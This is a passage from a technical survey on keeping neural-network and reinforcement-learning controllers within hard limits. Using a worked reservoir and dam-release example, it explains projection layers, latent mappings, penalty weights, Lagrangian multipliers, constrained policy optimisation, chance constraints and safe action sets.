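Projection can correct the actions of a finished policy, or it can serve as the network's last layer during training, called a *differentiable projection layer*. The training algorithm improves the weights by calculating how a small change in each would alter the final action, so it must also calculate how the projected action changes with the proposal. For example, when the proposal is (0.5, 1.5), raising the first dam's proposed release by 0.1 changes the projected releases from (1, 2) to (1.05, 1.95). The algorithm can use this relationship to train the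 network on the releases that actually reach the river.

For linear limits, finding the closest permitted action means minimising a squared distance, which is a quadratic program. Kasaura and colleagues describe two earlier systems that put a solver for such problems inside the network. OptLayer handles linear limits, and PROF handles a broader class of convex ones. Limits are convex if every point on the straight line between any two permitted actions is also permitted. These layers are slow because the solver has to run for every action, and in training for every example in every batch.

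Raising both proposals by 0.1 near (0.5, 1.5) leaves the result at (1, 2), so the training algorithm gets no learning signal from that change. A later section covers this loss of signal and compares the layers' benchmark results.

### HardNet

Min and Azizan avoid the solver for many linear limits. They write the limits as $b^l \le A y \le b^u$, where each row of the matrix $A$ describes one quantity to keep between a lower and an upper bound. Their closed-form layer, HardNet-Aff, computes

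$$a = y + A^{+}\big[\text{ReLU}(b^l - Ay) - \text{ReLU}(Ay - b^u)\big]$$

The two ReLU terms measure how far each quantity is below its lower bound or above its upper bound, and $A^{+}$, the pseudoinverse of $A$, converts these gaps into changes to the action. If the only limit is on the total release, $A$ is the single row (1, 1) and $A^{+}$ adds half of any shortfall to each dam's release. The proposal (0.5, 1.5) then becomes (1, 2), as with ordinary projection.

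With several rows, the layer changes only the quantities that break a limit. If a second row limits the first dam's release to between 0 and 4, the proposed 0.5 is within that limit, so it stays. The second dam has to make up the whole shortfall, which gives (0.5, 2.5). This result meets both limits but is farther from the proposal than (1, 2).

The formula cannot take a third row for the second dam's range. It would then have to keep the first release at 0.5, keep the second at 1.5 and raise their total to 3, which is impossible. The rows must be independent, so there can be no more rows than actions. One workaround is to enforce the individual ranges with two sigmoids and the total with HardNet. This works here because the correction never raises either release above 3. If the second dam could release at most 1, however, the correction would change a proposal of (0.5, 0.9) to (1.3, 1.7)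 and break that dam's limit.

Zhao, Lee and colleagues (2026) remove the restriction in *CAffNet* by trying combinations of limits. When a proposal breaks a limit, their layer considers every group of limits no larger than the number of actions. For each group, it moves the proposal to where those limits hold exactly. It then discards any result that breaks another limit and keeps the closest remaining candidate. They prove that at least one candidate remains if the permitted set is not empty. The two dams have five one-sided limits, which form 15 groups. Ten dams with a minimum and a maximum each would have up to 616,665 groups, so the method suits problems with few actions or few limits.

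For convex limits that are not linear, Min and Azizan describe HardNet-Cvx, which does need a solver to find the closest permitted action.

A layer that always released 3 from each dam would also meet every limit, but it would be useless as a controller. Min and Azizan therefore prove that their layers do not restrict the network in this way. By the *universal approximation theorem*, a large enough ordinary network can come as close as desired to any continuous function on a bounded range of inputs. They extend this result to networks with a HardNet layer and functions that meet the limits. For HardNet-Cvx, the main step of the proof is that projection onto a convex set never moves a proposal farther from any point in the set. If the ideal pair is (1.5, 1.5), the proposal (0.5, 1.5) is off by 1, and its projection (1, 2) is off by only 0.71. HardNet-Aff can increase the error, but only by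 a bounded factor. The theorem applies only when the network can meet the limits for every input, and it guarantees that a good network exists but not that training will find it.

Min and Azizan also tested HardNet-Aff outside the training range. They trained it and a plain network to fit a curve with known limits, using 50 points from the middle of the curve's range, then tested both on the whole range. The plain network broke the limits by up to 3.16 and had a mean squared error of 1.85. HardNet-Aff never broke the limits and had an error of 0.16, because the limits kept the fitted curve near the right values where there were no training data. When the training points covered the whole range, HardNet-Aff was slightly less accurate than the plain network.

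Their control experiment used a simulated wheeled robot that had to approach a target without hitting two obstacles. Each obstacle had a *control barrier function*, which is positive at a safe distance and zero at the edge of the safe region. Restricting how fast this function could fall put a linear limit on the robot's acceleration at every step.

| Method | Cost | Largest violation | Run time (ms) | Training (minutes) |
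|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain network | 421.9 | 157.6 | 0.23 | 256 |
| Network with penalties for violations | 480.1 | 6.9 | 0.22 | 255 |
| DC3 (repeated small corrections) | 480.2 | 6.9 | 15.7 | 638 |
| HardNet-Aff | 518.9 | 0 | 2.7 | 370 |
| Conventional controller with projection | 948.3 | 0 | 579.3 | none |

Meeting the limits raised the cost by 23% compared with the plain network, and the layer made the network about 12 times slower to run. The conventional controller also met the limits, but at almost twice HardNet's cost, because its designers had ignored the obstacles and projection only kept it close to its original plan. The penalty method and DC3 violated the barrier limits, but these are stricter than avoiding a collision, and their robots appeared to avoid the obstacles in the example that Min and Azizan plotted.

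### Curved limits

Some limits are not linear in the actions. A dam's power output, for instance, depends on the release multiplied by the height of the water above the turbines, and this height itself falls as the dam releases water over several days. Goertzen, Alim and colleagues (2026), in *HardNet++*, handle such limits by repeated approximation. At each pass, the layer replaces every curved limit with the straight line that best fits it near the current action $y_k$, then takes a HardNet step towards meeting these simpler limits:

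$$y_{k+1} = y_k - J^{\top}\big(JJ^{\top} + \varepsilon I\big)^{-1} r(y_k)$$

Here $r$ is the amount by which each limit is broken, $J$ contains the slopes of the limits, $I$ is the identity matrix and $\varepsilon$ is a positive number called the damping. Damping shortens the steps, which keeps the action in the region where the straight-line approximations are accurate. It also lets the action move a little across the boundaries of limits that already hold. Without it, the layer can get stuck, because a HardNet step has to stay parallel to those boundaries even where they curve away. Damping also ensures that the inverse exists for any number of limits, so the rows no longer have to be independent.

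The drawback is that repeated passes may leave a small violation, even with a linear limit such as the two dams' minimum total of 3. With $\varepsilon = 2$, each pass halves the shortfall. Starting from (0.5, 1.5), the total rises from 2 to 2.5, then 2.75, then 2.875. After ten passes it is still 0.001 short. Goertzen and colleagues prove that violations shrink by at least a fixed factor per pass, so enough passes bring them below any chosen tolerance, but this does not guarantee that they reach zero. A designer who can tolerate no shortfall could aim for a total of 3.01 and stop once the total is less than 0.01 below that target.

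The proof also requires that the limits not change too abruptly, that the damping be large enough, and that wherever a limit is broken, some direction clearly reduces the violation. A curved limit can fail this last condition if it has a flat spot, where the layer could stop before reaching the permitted set.

Goertzen and colleagues tested HardNet++ on another simulated wheeled robot, which had to drive round an obstacle. The network planned ten steps at once, which meant 50 numbers subject to 80 limits, and the layer made 500 passes. Over 100 starting positions, the value that the plans were meant to minimise was 1.4% higher on average than with a standard optimiser, and 18% higher in the worst case. The figures were 14% and 122% for DC3, and 25% and 123% for a network trained with penalties. HardNet++ broke the obstacle limit of 1 by at most 0.006, and the limits on speed and turning by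 at most 0.01. The equations of motion were also treated as limits, and HardNet++ broke them by up to 0.058, so some plans relied on movements that the robot could not make exactly. DC3 met these equations perfectly but broke the obstacle limit by up to 0.066. Goertzen and colleagues give no run times for HardNet++, and each of the 500 passes requires solving a system of linear equations.

*FSNet* (2025) also reduces violations step by step inside the network, and Zhao and colleagues note that it too needs enough iterations to reach a given tolerance. Other iterative layers can stay inside the permitted set throughout. *Enforcing Ellipsoidal Constraints in Neural Networks with a Polynomial Safety Layer* (2026) does this for limits shaped like ellipsoids. If the layer stops early, the action is farther from the closest permitted one but still inside the set. In simulated flights through narrow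 mazes, a drone with this layer never touched a wall at any tested stage of training, even before training, when every flight without the layer hit a wall. The policy and layer together take up about 36 kilobytes of memory on a microcontroller.

Other permitted sets have gaps. If a dam's turbines vibrated dangerously at releases between 3 and 5, the permitted releases would be 1 to 3 and 5 to 8. This set is not convex. *ShardNet* (2026) represents such a set as a union of pieces with flat sides and uses a classification network within its projection layer to handle the choice between them. Some pieces may be empty for some inputs, but at least one must always contain a permitted action.

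### Mapping from a latent space

The network can output a point in a *latent space* instead of a proposed release. A latent space is a simple set of coordinates that a separate mapping translates into permitted actions. The sigmoid formula is the simplest case, since $z$ is only a coordinate along the permitted interval.

Konstantinov and Utkin (2023), in *A New Computationally Simple Approach for Implementing Neural Networks*, extend the rescaled interval to convex sets of any dimension. Their network outputs a direction and a number $s$. The mapping starts from a fixed interior point, finds the distance to the edge of the set in that direction, and moves a fraction $\sigma(s)$ of that distance. For example, starting from (3, 3) and moving towards (0.5, 1.5), $s = 0$ gives the point halfway to the edge, (2.06, 2.44). Konstantinov and Utkin prove that every output is permitted and that every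 permitted action is reachable, although reaching the edge requires an infinite $s$. *HoP* (2025) also extends the rescaled interval to more dimensions, using polar coordinates. *Bridging Reinforcement Learning and Optimal Control via Feasible Action Mapping* (2026) develops mappings that also work in reverse, so a designer can convert a human operator's past actions into latent coordinates and train on them.

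These mappings come from geometry, and their guarantees are exact. Other researchers train a second network to do the mapping, which also works for sets with complicated shapes. Brahmanage, Ling and Kumar (2025), in *Leveraging Constraint Violation Signals For Action-Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, use a normalizing flow, a network that bends one space into another without tearing or folding it. They feed it random latent points $u$ and adjust it to minimise the average of

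$$\lambda\, CV\big(f(u, s), s\big) - \log\lvert\det J_f(u; s)\rvert$$

where $f$ is the mapping, $s$ is the state and $CV$ is the total amount by which an action breaks the limits. They set the weight $\lambda$ to 1,000. The second term measures how much the mapping spreads nearby points apart. Without it, the flow could send every latent point to the same safe action. Once the flow is trained, they freeze it, and the policy learns to choose latent points.

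A low average does not rule out individual violations. In eight simulated robot tasks, between 0.01% and 5% of the flow's actions broke a limit during training. At 5%, a daily dam controller would propose an illegal release on about 18 days a year. Brahmanage and colleagues therefore project any such action back into the permitted set, and the guarantee comes entirely from this projection. In two further tasks, a spaceship had to avoid walls and the method had to estimate the limits from data. Because the projection used these estimates, violations still ended 11% and 12% of the training runs. *Improving Feasibility via Fast Autoencoder-Based Projections* (2026) describes a method that also learns its mapping but omits the final correction, for uses where speed matters more than meeting the limits every time.

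### Today's limit and later ones

All these layers keep the network's output within a set of actions that the designer specifies. If this is the feasible set, they enforce only the current day's limits. In the dry season described earlier, the sigmoid layer still lets the policy use nearly all the available water in three days. On the fourth day, the upper bound is below the legal minimum, so no output formula can produce a permitted release.

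Training might teach the policy to save water, but the layer does not require it to. The designer could make the layer require this by giving it the smaller safe action set, without changing the formulas. *Provably Safe, Yet Scalable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a projection layer of the HardNet-Cvx kind with limits that keep the system in states from which it can always remain safe.

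## Training under constraints: penalties, multipliers and cost budgets

Unlike the output layers in the last section, training does not need a formula for the permitted actions. The designer scores each violation in simulation, and the learning algorithm changes the policy to improve the score. Because the score covers many days, training can also teach a policy to save water for a drought, but it cannot rule out an illegal release.

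### What a penalty buys

The simplest method subtracts a penalty $p\,x$ from the reward, where $x$ is the shortfall below the legal minimum release and $p$ is a weight. Suppose each unit of water delivered to farms later in the season earns 3 points in the example reservoir. A policy that releases 0.5 units today instead of the required 1 saves 0.5 units, which later earn 1.5 points. With $p = 2$, the penalty is 1 point, so breaking the law increases the total reward. With $p = 4$, the penalty is 2 points and breaking the law reduces the total reward. But if a drought raises the value of water to 5 points per unit, the saved water earns 2.5 points, and breaking the law increases the total reward again.

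Setting $p$ above the highest price of water is not enough, because most shortfalls result from water released weeks earlier. An extra unit released today earns 3 for certain, but leaves the river a unit short only if a drought follows. If the chance of that is 5%, the expected penalty is $0.05p$, so $p$ must exceed 60 to deter the release. If the shortfall would come 100 days later and training uses a discount factor of 0.99 a day, the penalty is multiplied by about 0.37, so $p$ must exceed 164.

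The shape of the penalty also affects whether training can eliminate the shortfall. With a squared penalty of weight $p$, the policy's net gain from a shortfall $x$ is $3x - p x^2$, which is largest at $x = 3/(2p)$. A weight of 10 leaves a shortfall of 0.15 and a weight of 100 leaves 0.015. No finite weight brings it to zero, because the squared penalty on a small enough shortfall is always less than the gain. An unsquared penalty can bring it to exactly zero if the weight is high enough.

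Very large penalty weights make learning harder. If a drought occurs in one simulated decade out of five, the policy learns nothing about the limit from the other four, and the penalty in the fifth outweighs everything else. *LLM-Guided Safe Reinforcement Learning for Energy System Topology Reconfiguration* (2026) describes the extreme case in an electricity grid, where any violation counts as failure. Early exploration then produces only yes-or-no signals, which do not indicate how to improve the policy. The paper proposes a weighted penalty on the share of overloaded power lines and the share of junctions with abnormal voltage. This gives the algorithm a smoother signal, but it turns two hard limits into soft ones.

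### Penalties in reservoir studies

Sadeghi Tabas and Samadi (2024), in *Fill-and-Spill*, trained policies for Folsom Reservoir in California with the reward

$$r_t = GP_t - D_t^2 + P_t$$

where $GP_t$ is the power generated, $D_t$ is the unmet water demand and $P_t$ is a negative number when the reservoir breaks a system requirement. They penalised spills too large for the river channel far more heavily than shortages. The minimum release did not depend on the penalty, because the program scaled the policy's output to the permitted range, as in the last section. Salaorni and colleagues leave the weights in their Lake Como simulator to the user, so two people can train policies for the same lake that treat a low water level quite differently.

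A study of Ecuador's Guayas basin, *Deep Reinforcement Learning for complex hydropower management* (2025), relied on penalties for all its operating limits. Each hour, the policy set the power of two turbines at the small Baba reservoir and the opening of a gate that sends water to a much larger reservoir downstream. The training algorithm, soft actor-critic, rewards a policy for varied actions as well as high scores, so that it keeps exploring. The reward was the revenue from both power plants, minus penalties for high water levels, inefficient turbine settings, frequent starts and stops, and flow over an uncontrolled spillway.

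Training used synthetic inflows for 1950–2015. In simulations with the inflows of 2015–2024, the policies earned between 2.13% and 9.43% more than the operators' actual 153.7 million dollars. One policy cut the highest peak flow over the spillway by 9%, from 1,136 to 1,035 cubic metres per second, but it was not the policy that earned the most. These gains depend on the accuracy of the simulator, which was partly a neural network trained on records from the same decade. Its estimate of total earnings under the operators' real decisions was off by 0.89%, which is much smaller than the largest gains. But a policy can make decisions that the operators never made, and the records cannot be used to check the simulator's accuracy for those decisions.

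The study shows that a penalty can reduce spills while revenue rises, but it doesn't test a minimum release. The simulator calculates the ecological flow from the water level, the policy has no direct control over it, and none of the penalties covers it. The spill penalty also only lowers the policy's reward for spilling, without setting a maximum spill.

### Trade-offs instead of weights

A designer who is unsure of the right weight can treat each concern as a separate objective and choose among the results. This is what the evolutionary version of direct policy search does. It looks for the *Pareto set*, the policies that cannot improve on one objective without losing on another. Suppose that it finds three for the example reservoir:

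| Policy | Revenue (million dollars a year) | Days below the minimum release (a year) |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 10 |
| B | 6 | 4 |
| C | 4 | 0 |

Someone who can tolerate four days a year would choose B, but B doesn't score highest at any penalty per day. A scores highest when the penalty is below 0.6 million a day, and C does when it is above that. Giuliani and colleagues point out that methods that combine objectives with weights can miss options like B, and that they also need a new optimisation for every set of weights. An evolutionary algorithm can approximate the whole set of trade-offs in one run.

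*Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Water Management* (Osika, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2025) compared this evolutionary method with three reinforcement learning algorithms on a model of the Nile. Each policy controlled the monthly releases from four dams for 20 years. The four objectives were irrigation in Egypt, irrigation in Sudan, hydropower in Ethiopia and keeping Egypt's High Aswan reservoir above the level it needs to generate power. Each set of policies was scored by its hypervolume, which grows as the set covers better and more varied trade-offs. The best reinforcement learning algorithm reached 68% of the evolutionary method's hypervolume, and the other two reached 10% and 1%.

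The evolutionary method evaluated 20,000 policies. If each evaluation covered all 240 months, it simulated 24 times as many months as each of its rivals. The minimum level at Aswan was one of the four objectives, so a policy can belong to the Pareto set because it does well on irrigation, even if it often lets the lake fall too low. The evolutionary method found 327 policies, and someone still has to reject those that break the limit too often.

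The US federal energy regulator sets fixed minimum flows for the Conowingo Dam on the Susquehanna River. In *Improving the protection of aquatic ecosystems by dynamically constraining reservoir operation*, Giuliani, Castelletti and Reed (2014) tried to protect the river with a rule that varies with the season and the water level. They first optimised policies for six objectives, including an index of how far flows fell short of the federal requirement. Of each policy's 32 parameters, they identified those that best explained the index, 18 by one method and 8 by another. They then optimised the policy again for the main water users alone, but kept those parameters close to their values in the policy that was best for the river.

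In simulation, two selected policies earned 17.6 and 18.6 million dollars a year more from hydropower than current operation, and lowered the shortage index by 0.032 and 0.038. Most of the other policies did at least as well on the index as current rules. So a flexible rule can be better than a fixed minimum for both the river and the power company, at least by this measure. But the new limits apply to the policy's parameters, not to the water it releases, so they don't prevent a release below the federal minimum on a particular day. A policy with a good index can still cause severe shortages on some days.

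### A budget and a price

The most common framework for learning under limits, the *constrained Markov decision process*, uses the cap on expected total cost from the first section and leaves it to the algorithm to find the penalty. The problem is to find the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi J_r(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $J_r$ and $J_c$ are the expected total reward and cost, usually with a discount on later steps, and $d$ is the budget.

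To solve this, the algorithm combines both parts into one formula, the *Lagrangian*:

$$L(\pi, \lambda) = J_r(\pi) - \lambda\,\big(J_c(\pi) - d\big), \qquad \lambda \ge 0$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ sets how much $L$ falls for each unit of cost. For a given policy, consider the smallest value $L$ can take over all non-negative $\lambda$. If the policy is over budget, raising $\lambda$ without limit drives $L$ towards minus infinity. If the policy is within budget, $L$ is smallest at $\lambda = 0$, where it equals the plain reward. A policy that maximises this smallest value therefore solves the original problem. *Sauté RL* (Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues, 2022) gives the same argument with the signs reversed, because it minimises a cost instead of maximising a reward.

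In practice the two sides take turns. For a fixed $\lambda$, the policy faces an ordinary learning problem with a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of cost. The multiplier then moves in the direction that lowers $L$. The slope of $L$ with respect to $\lambda$ is $-(J_c - d)$, so with step size $\eta$ the update is

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta\,(J_c - d)\big)$$

The price rises while the policy is over budget and falls while it is under.

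With the three policies in the table, a budget of four days a year, $\eta = 0.1$ and a starting multiplier of 0.5, A scores $10 - 0.5 \times 10 = 5$ and the others score 4, so training selects A. A leaves the river short on ten days, so the multiplier rises to $0.5 + 0.1 \times (10 - 4) = 1.1$. C now scores best, and the multiplier falls to 0.7 and then 0.3. Training then selects A again, the multiplier rises to 0.9 and falls back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. In each cycle of five updates, training selects A twice and C three times. The average is exactly four days a year, but neither policy leaves the river short on exactly four days. If training stops while A is selected, the designer gets a policy that leaves the river short on ten days a year.

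### What the algorithms guarantee

The method of taking turns rests on a theorem that constrained Markov decision processes have *zero duality gap*, meaning that the best reward within the budget equals the value of $L$ at the best price. In the example, an operator who uses A in 40% of years and C in the rest averages four short days and earns 6.4 million, which is more than B earns. At a price of 0.6, A and C both give $L = 6.4$, which matches the operator's earnings. If the operator had to keep to one policy, the best choice would be B, which earns 6 million, and there would be a gap of 0.4 million.

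The theorem therefore requires policies that can act at random, and at least one policy that stays under the budget by some margin. It allows the algorithm to search for a single multiplier instead of handling the limit directly. It does not guarantee that training will find the best policy for each multiplier, and a neural network that cannot represent every policy may leave a small duality gap.

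*PID control* of the multiplier reduces its swings during training. The standard update adds up all past violations, so the multiplier keeps rising until the cost is back within budget, and by then it is too high. PID control, the standard method in thermostats and cruise control, also uses the present excess and how fast the cost is rising. Suppose the multiplier starts at 0 and the yearly cost falls from 10 to 6 to 4, with a budget of 4. The standard update, with a step size of 0.1, gives multipliers of 0.6, 0.8 and 0.8. Adding 0.1 times the present excess gives 1.2, 1.0 and 0.8, so the multiplier starts higher and falls as the cost approaches the budget. *Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* (2022) lists PID control as one of the two most successful approaches of its time. It makes training steadier but does not guarantee that the final policy stays within budget.

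*Constrained policy optimisation*, or CPO, checks the budget at every update of the policy. As Sootla and colleagues describe it, CPO adds the constraints to an existing method, trust region policy optimisation, which keeps each new policy close to the last. Among the nearby policies whose estimated cost is within budget, CPO picks the one with the highest estimated reward. If the update is solved exactly, the true cost of the new policy exceeds the budget by at most

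$$\frac{\sqrt{2\delta}\;\gamma\,\epsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

where $\delta$ limits the size of the update, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\epsilon$ is the largest change in expected cost, in any state, from following the new policy for one step. With $\delta = 0.01$, $\gamma = 0.99$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 140. Yet a cost of at most 1 a day can never reach a discounted total above 100, so with these numbers the bound rules nothing out. Practical versions of CPO also approximate the update and can overshoot for that reason too.

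### Why a budget is not a hard limit

Even if the training algorithm works perfectly, a policy for the example reservoir can still miss the minimum release on 1% of days, because its budget allows it. Over 100 years that is 365 days, and they may all fall in one drought. The river would then be dry for a year, long enough to kill everything the limit was meant to protect.

Training tends to concentrate the allowed short days in droughts, because the multiplier applies the same penalty to every short day and water is worth most during a drought.

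Discounting loosens the budget further. With a discount factor of 0.99 a day and a discounted budget of 5, a policy could supply the river for 299 days and then never release water again, because the discounted cost of all the later dry days is only 4.95. Averaging the cost over all days avoids this problem, but that kind of budget allowed the dry year.

### Stricter budgets

Setting the budget to zero, as Wagner and colleagues do in SB-TRPO, removes the allowance. But the multiplier can then never fall, and no policy can have a cost below the budget, so the usual condition for zero duality gap fails. This causes no problem in the three-policy example, because C scores highest once the multiplier exceeds 0.6 and continues to do so as the multiplier rises.

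Rare events are a bigger problem. If droughts come in one year out of 50 and each training batch covers ten separate years, 82% of batches contain no drought. In those batches, training measures no violations even for a policy that would run the river dry in a drought. More simulation helps, but a policy that breaks no limit in 1,000 independent simulated years could still break one in up to about 0.3% of years (at 95% confidence). Even that estimate depends on how realistic the simulated weather is.

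*Chance constraints* instead cap the probability of a violation. *Real-time Coordination of Cascaded Hydropower under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (Cohn, Qi and colleagues, 2026) applies one to a chain of dams on the Lower Columbia River. The releases have fixed limits, and the storage in all the reservoirs must stay within bounds each hour with a chosen probability. The operator meets this constraint by keeping a margin. For example, if the forecast inflow is 2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, a plan that assumes only 0.84 will have enough water 99% of the time.

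Cohn and colleagues model how the forecasts at each dam become less certain when the dam upstream releases more. Compared with ignoring this effect, including it reduced an overall measure of violations by up to 34.2% and produced up to 12.8 gigawatt-hours more electricity in a year. The method depends on a model of the inflow and its errors, and it solves an optimisation problem every hour. Cohn and colleagues note that reinforcement learning gives no explicit guarantee of meeting reservoir limits at a chosen reliability. Even with a perfect model, a 1% risk each hour allows up to 88 hours of violations in an average year, and the constraint does not limit how severe they are.

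*Tail-risk measures* do take severity into account. The best known, conditional value at risk (CVaR), is the average over the worst outcomes, such as the worst 5% of years. For a total cost $C$ and a level $\alpha$ of 95%, it is

$$\text{CVaR}_\alpha(C) = \min_\nu \Big( \nu + \frac{1}{1-\alpha}\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max(0,\, C - \nu)\big] \Big)$$

Here $\nu$ ends up at the boundary between the ordinary years and the worst ones. Suppose that in 100 simulated years, the river is short on 60 days in one year, on 10 days in each of four others and never in the remaining 95. The average is one day a year, which is within a budget of 3.65. The CVaR is the average of the worst five years, which is 20, so this policy would exceed a cap of 3.65 on the CVaR. A policy with three short days in each of those five years would still meet the cap. Only a cap of zero rules out every violation, and this is the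 same as a zero budget because costs are never negative.

Sootla and colleagues require the total cost to stay within budget *almost surely*, meaning with probability one, in every possible run and not just on average. Their method adds the remaining budget $z$ to what the policy reads:

$$z_{t+1} = \frac{z_t - c_t}{\gamma}, \qquad z_0 = d$$

If a policy has a budget of five short days and has used two, its remaining budget $z$ is 3, ignoring the discount. The policy observes $z$ and can learn to become more careful as it falls. Policies trained in the usual way do not have this information. When the budget runs out, the method replaces the reward with an infinite penalty. Sootla and colleagues prove that, for systems without randomness, this gives the same best policies as the original problem. The method works with any reinforcement learning algorithm, and one policy can learn to handle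 many budgets because the budget is the starting value of $z$.

A computer cannot train with an infinite penalty, so Sootla and colleagues use a large finite one. They prove that the best achievable value approaches that of the infinite case as the penalty grows. With any finite penalty, though, the best policy still violates the constraint if doing so brings enough reward, as it did with $p = 2$. Even an infinite penalty allows five short days if the budget is five. It enforces a hard limit only when the budget is zero and some policy can meet it.

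*Effects of Safety State Augmentation on Safe Exploration* argues that knowing the remaining budget also helps the policy when the limit applies only on average. It proposes changing the budget automatically during training, which can reduce violations while the policy is still learning.

*Reinforcement Learning with Almost Sure Constraints* (2021) calculates the smallest budget with which a policy can succeed from each state. Suppose the example reservoir faces a 60-day drought with an inflow of 0.5 a day. If storage starts at 40, the reservoir can release 1 a day until exactly the end of the drought, so the smallest budget is zero. If storage starts at 30, there is enough water for only 50 full releases, so the smallest budget is ten days. The paper argues that hard limits can help learning, because this calculation separates workable policies from unworkable ones. But the calculation needs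 at least an approximate model of which states can follow which. According to a review of earlier work in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026), finding the best policy can also be computationally hard when limits must hold with certainty at every step.

### Results on industrial problems

Researchers have mostly tested these algorithms on simulated robots. *SafeOR-Gym* (Ramanujam, Elyoumi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses nine tasks from operations research, the study of industrial planning and scheduling. It reports results for five algorithms on eight of the tasks and compares them with the best reward possible within every limit, which a conventional solver found. The table gives the results for TRPO-Lag, which combines a trust region with a multiplier and was one of the two best algorithms overall. Violation costs have different units in each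 task, so they can't be compared across rows, except that zero always means no violations.

| Task | Solver's reward | TRPO-Lag's reward | Violation cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding a power grid | −267.7 | −352 | 0 |
| Managing a supply chain | 11,266 | 7,198 | 0 |
| Scheduling maintenance | −1,222 | −1,273 | 19.85 |
| Switching power plants on and off | −197,258 | −218,334 | 9.19 |
| Running grid batteries | −54,173 | −90,266 | 0.02 |
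| Blending fuels or chemicals | 1,800 | 0.03 | 190 |
| Scheduling a chemical plant | 363.8 | −12.2 | 71 |
| The same, with machine assignments | 363.8 | −11.3 | 71 |

Ramanujam and colleagues judged that at least one algorithm learned each of the first four tasks reasonably well, meaning that it earned a reward within 35% of the solver's with few violations. On the last three, every algorithm earned almost nothing or lost money, and none avoided violations. These tasks involve liquids whose properties mix nonlinearly or yes-or-no decisions about machines, so small changes to a policy may not lead towards a permitted plan. The simulators also helped the algorithms stay within the limits by correcting many impossible actions before carrying them out.

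In two tasks, policies gained reward by violating the constraints. In the grid expansion task, DDPG-Lag achieved a reward of −19, far better than the best legal plan, with a violation cost of 689,140. In the maintenance task, P3O also earned a higher reward than the solver, with a violation cost of 752. Anyone comparing rewards alone would have chosen these two policies.

All five algorithms used a cost that adds up over time. *Cone-Constrained Safe Policy Learning With Finite-Step Improvement Guarantees* (Hao, Liu and Xu, 2026) replaces it with a measure of risk based on how soon and how badly a policy will break a limit. In its simplest form, the risk is $\gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps before the first violation. In the dry season from the first section, the policy of releasing as much water as possible breaks the limit after three days, so its risk is 0.97 with $\gamma = 0.99$.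 The policy that releases 1 a day lasts 40 days and has a risk of 0.67. A policy that never breaks a limit has a risk of zero. Saving water therefore counts as an improvement during training, even when both policies eventually fail.

Their algorithm computes two directions for changing the network's weights, one that raises the reward and one that lowers the risk. When the two conflict, adding them can make one of the goals worse. For a network with two weights, suppose (2, 0) raises the reward and (−0.6, 0.8) lowers the risk. Their sum, (1.4, 0.8), points slightly against the second direction, so a small step along the sum would increase the risk. The algorithm first removes from each direction the part that opposes the other, leaving (1.28, 0.96) and (0, 0.8). It then adds 1/3 of the first to 2/3 of the second to get (0.43, 0.85), which improves both goals.

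Hao and colleagues prove that every such step raises the reward and lowers the risk, if the algorithm computes both directions exactly and the step is small enough. Under a further condition, the risk comes within any chosen distance of the lowest achievable value after a finite number of steps, and stays there. These guarantees are stronger than those of CPO, but in practice the algorithm can only estimate the directions from samples. The lowest achievable risk may also be above zero, and even if it is zero, a risk close to it still allows violations.

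In experiments on four simulated robot tasks, the new method had far fewer episodes with a violation than most of the older ones:

| Method | Point robot | Car | Four-legged robot | Racing car |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CPO | 50.2% | 46.9% | 4.8% | 26.1% |
| PPO-Lag (multiplier) | 46.5% | 48.5% | 3.3% | 17.6% |
| Hao and colleagues | 4.9% | 0.5% | 0.3% | 4.5% |

Part of the difference arises because CPO and PPO-Lag limit the average cost rather than aim for episodes without violations. The new method also earned the highest reward with the point robot, but less than CPO with the racing car. In a simpler test, a car had to brake before an obstacle from 15 starting positions. With the new method, the car always stopped in time, at a cost 1.05% above the optimum on average. It also stopped every time with CPO, but at a cost 39% above the optimum. With PPO-Lag, it hit the obstacle at least once.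 Even so, violations in 4.9% of episodes would be far too many for a legal limit.

### Limits that really are averages

Many real limits apply to averages or totals, and a budget suits these. A licence might cap the water that a canal takes in an average year, or the operator might want to limit wear by averaging no more than two turbine starts a day. A hard daily limit would be needlessly strict for either, because quiet days can make up for busy ones. The designer can combine hard limits with budgets, using an output layer to enforce the minimum release and a multiplier to keep the average number of turbine starts within budget. Some designers also penalise the policy whenever another component has to correct its action.

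Most of these algorithms need no equations for the plant, only observed states, actions, rewards and costs. This is an advantage when the physics is too complicated to write down, as in a river system with several dams and uncertain rainfall. But training has to include violations for the algorithm to learn from, so a dam operator would train in a simulator, and the simulator's errors carry over to the policy.

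The multiplier also shows how much the operator would gain from a slightly looser limit. In the three-policy example it settles at about 0.6, so allowing one more short day a year would earn the operator 0.6 million dollars. A river authority could use that figure when deciding how strict the budget should be.

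## Working out which actions are safe

A shield's guarantee does not depend on training, because the shield checks every action against the safe action set, which takes later days into account. The check is quick once the designer has worked out this set, but finding the set is hard and requires a model of the plant and an assumption about the worst disturbances.

### Water for a drought, room for a flood

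In the example reservoir, call a day dry if the inflow is less than 1, because storage then falls even at the legal minimum release. Suppose that the inflow never drops below 0.4 and that a drought lasts at most 60 days. On the driest days the reservoir gains 0.4 and must release 1, so it loses 0.6. After $k$ dry days, up to $60 - k$ more may follow, so storage must be at least

$$10 + 0.6\,(60 - k)$$

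The minimum safe storage is 46 at the start of a drought, 28 halfway through and 10 at the end. A drought can start on any day, so storage has to be at least 46 on every ordinary day.

Floods set an upper limit in the same way. Suppose the worst flood brings in 12 units of water a day for five days. The outlets can release only 8 a day, so storage rises by 4 a day, or 20 in total. To stay within the capacity of 100, storage must be at or below 80 when the flood starts.

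On an ordinary day, with an inflow between 1 and 8, tomorrow's storage must therefore lie between 46 and 80. The safe releases are

$$\max(1,\; s + q - 80) \;\le\; a \;\le\; \min(8,\; s + q - 46)$$

With 50 in storage and an inflow of 2, the feasible set runs from 1 to 8, but the safe action set stops at 6. With 78 in storage and an inflow of 7, the safe action set runs from 5 to 8. The dry season in the first section began with 30 in storage, which under these assumptions is enough only once 27 dry days have passed.

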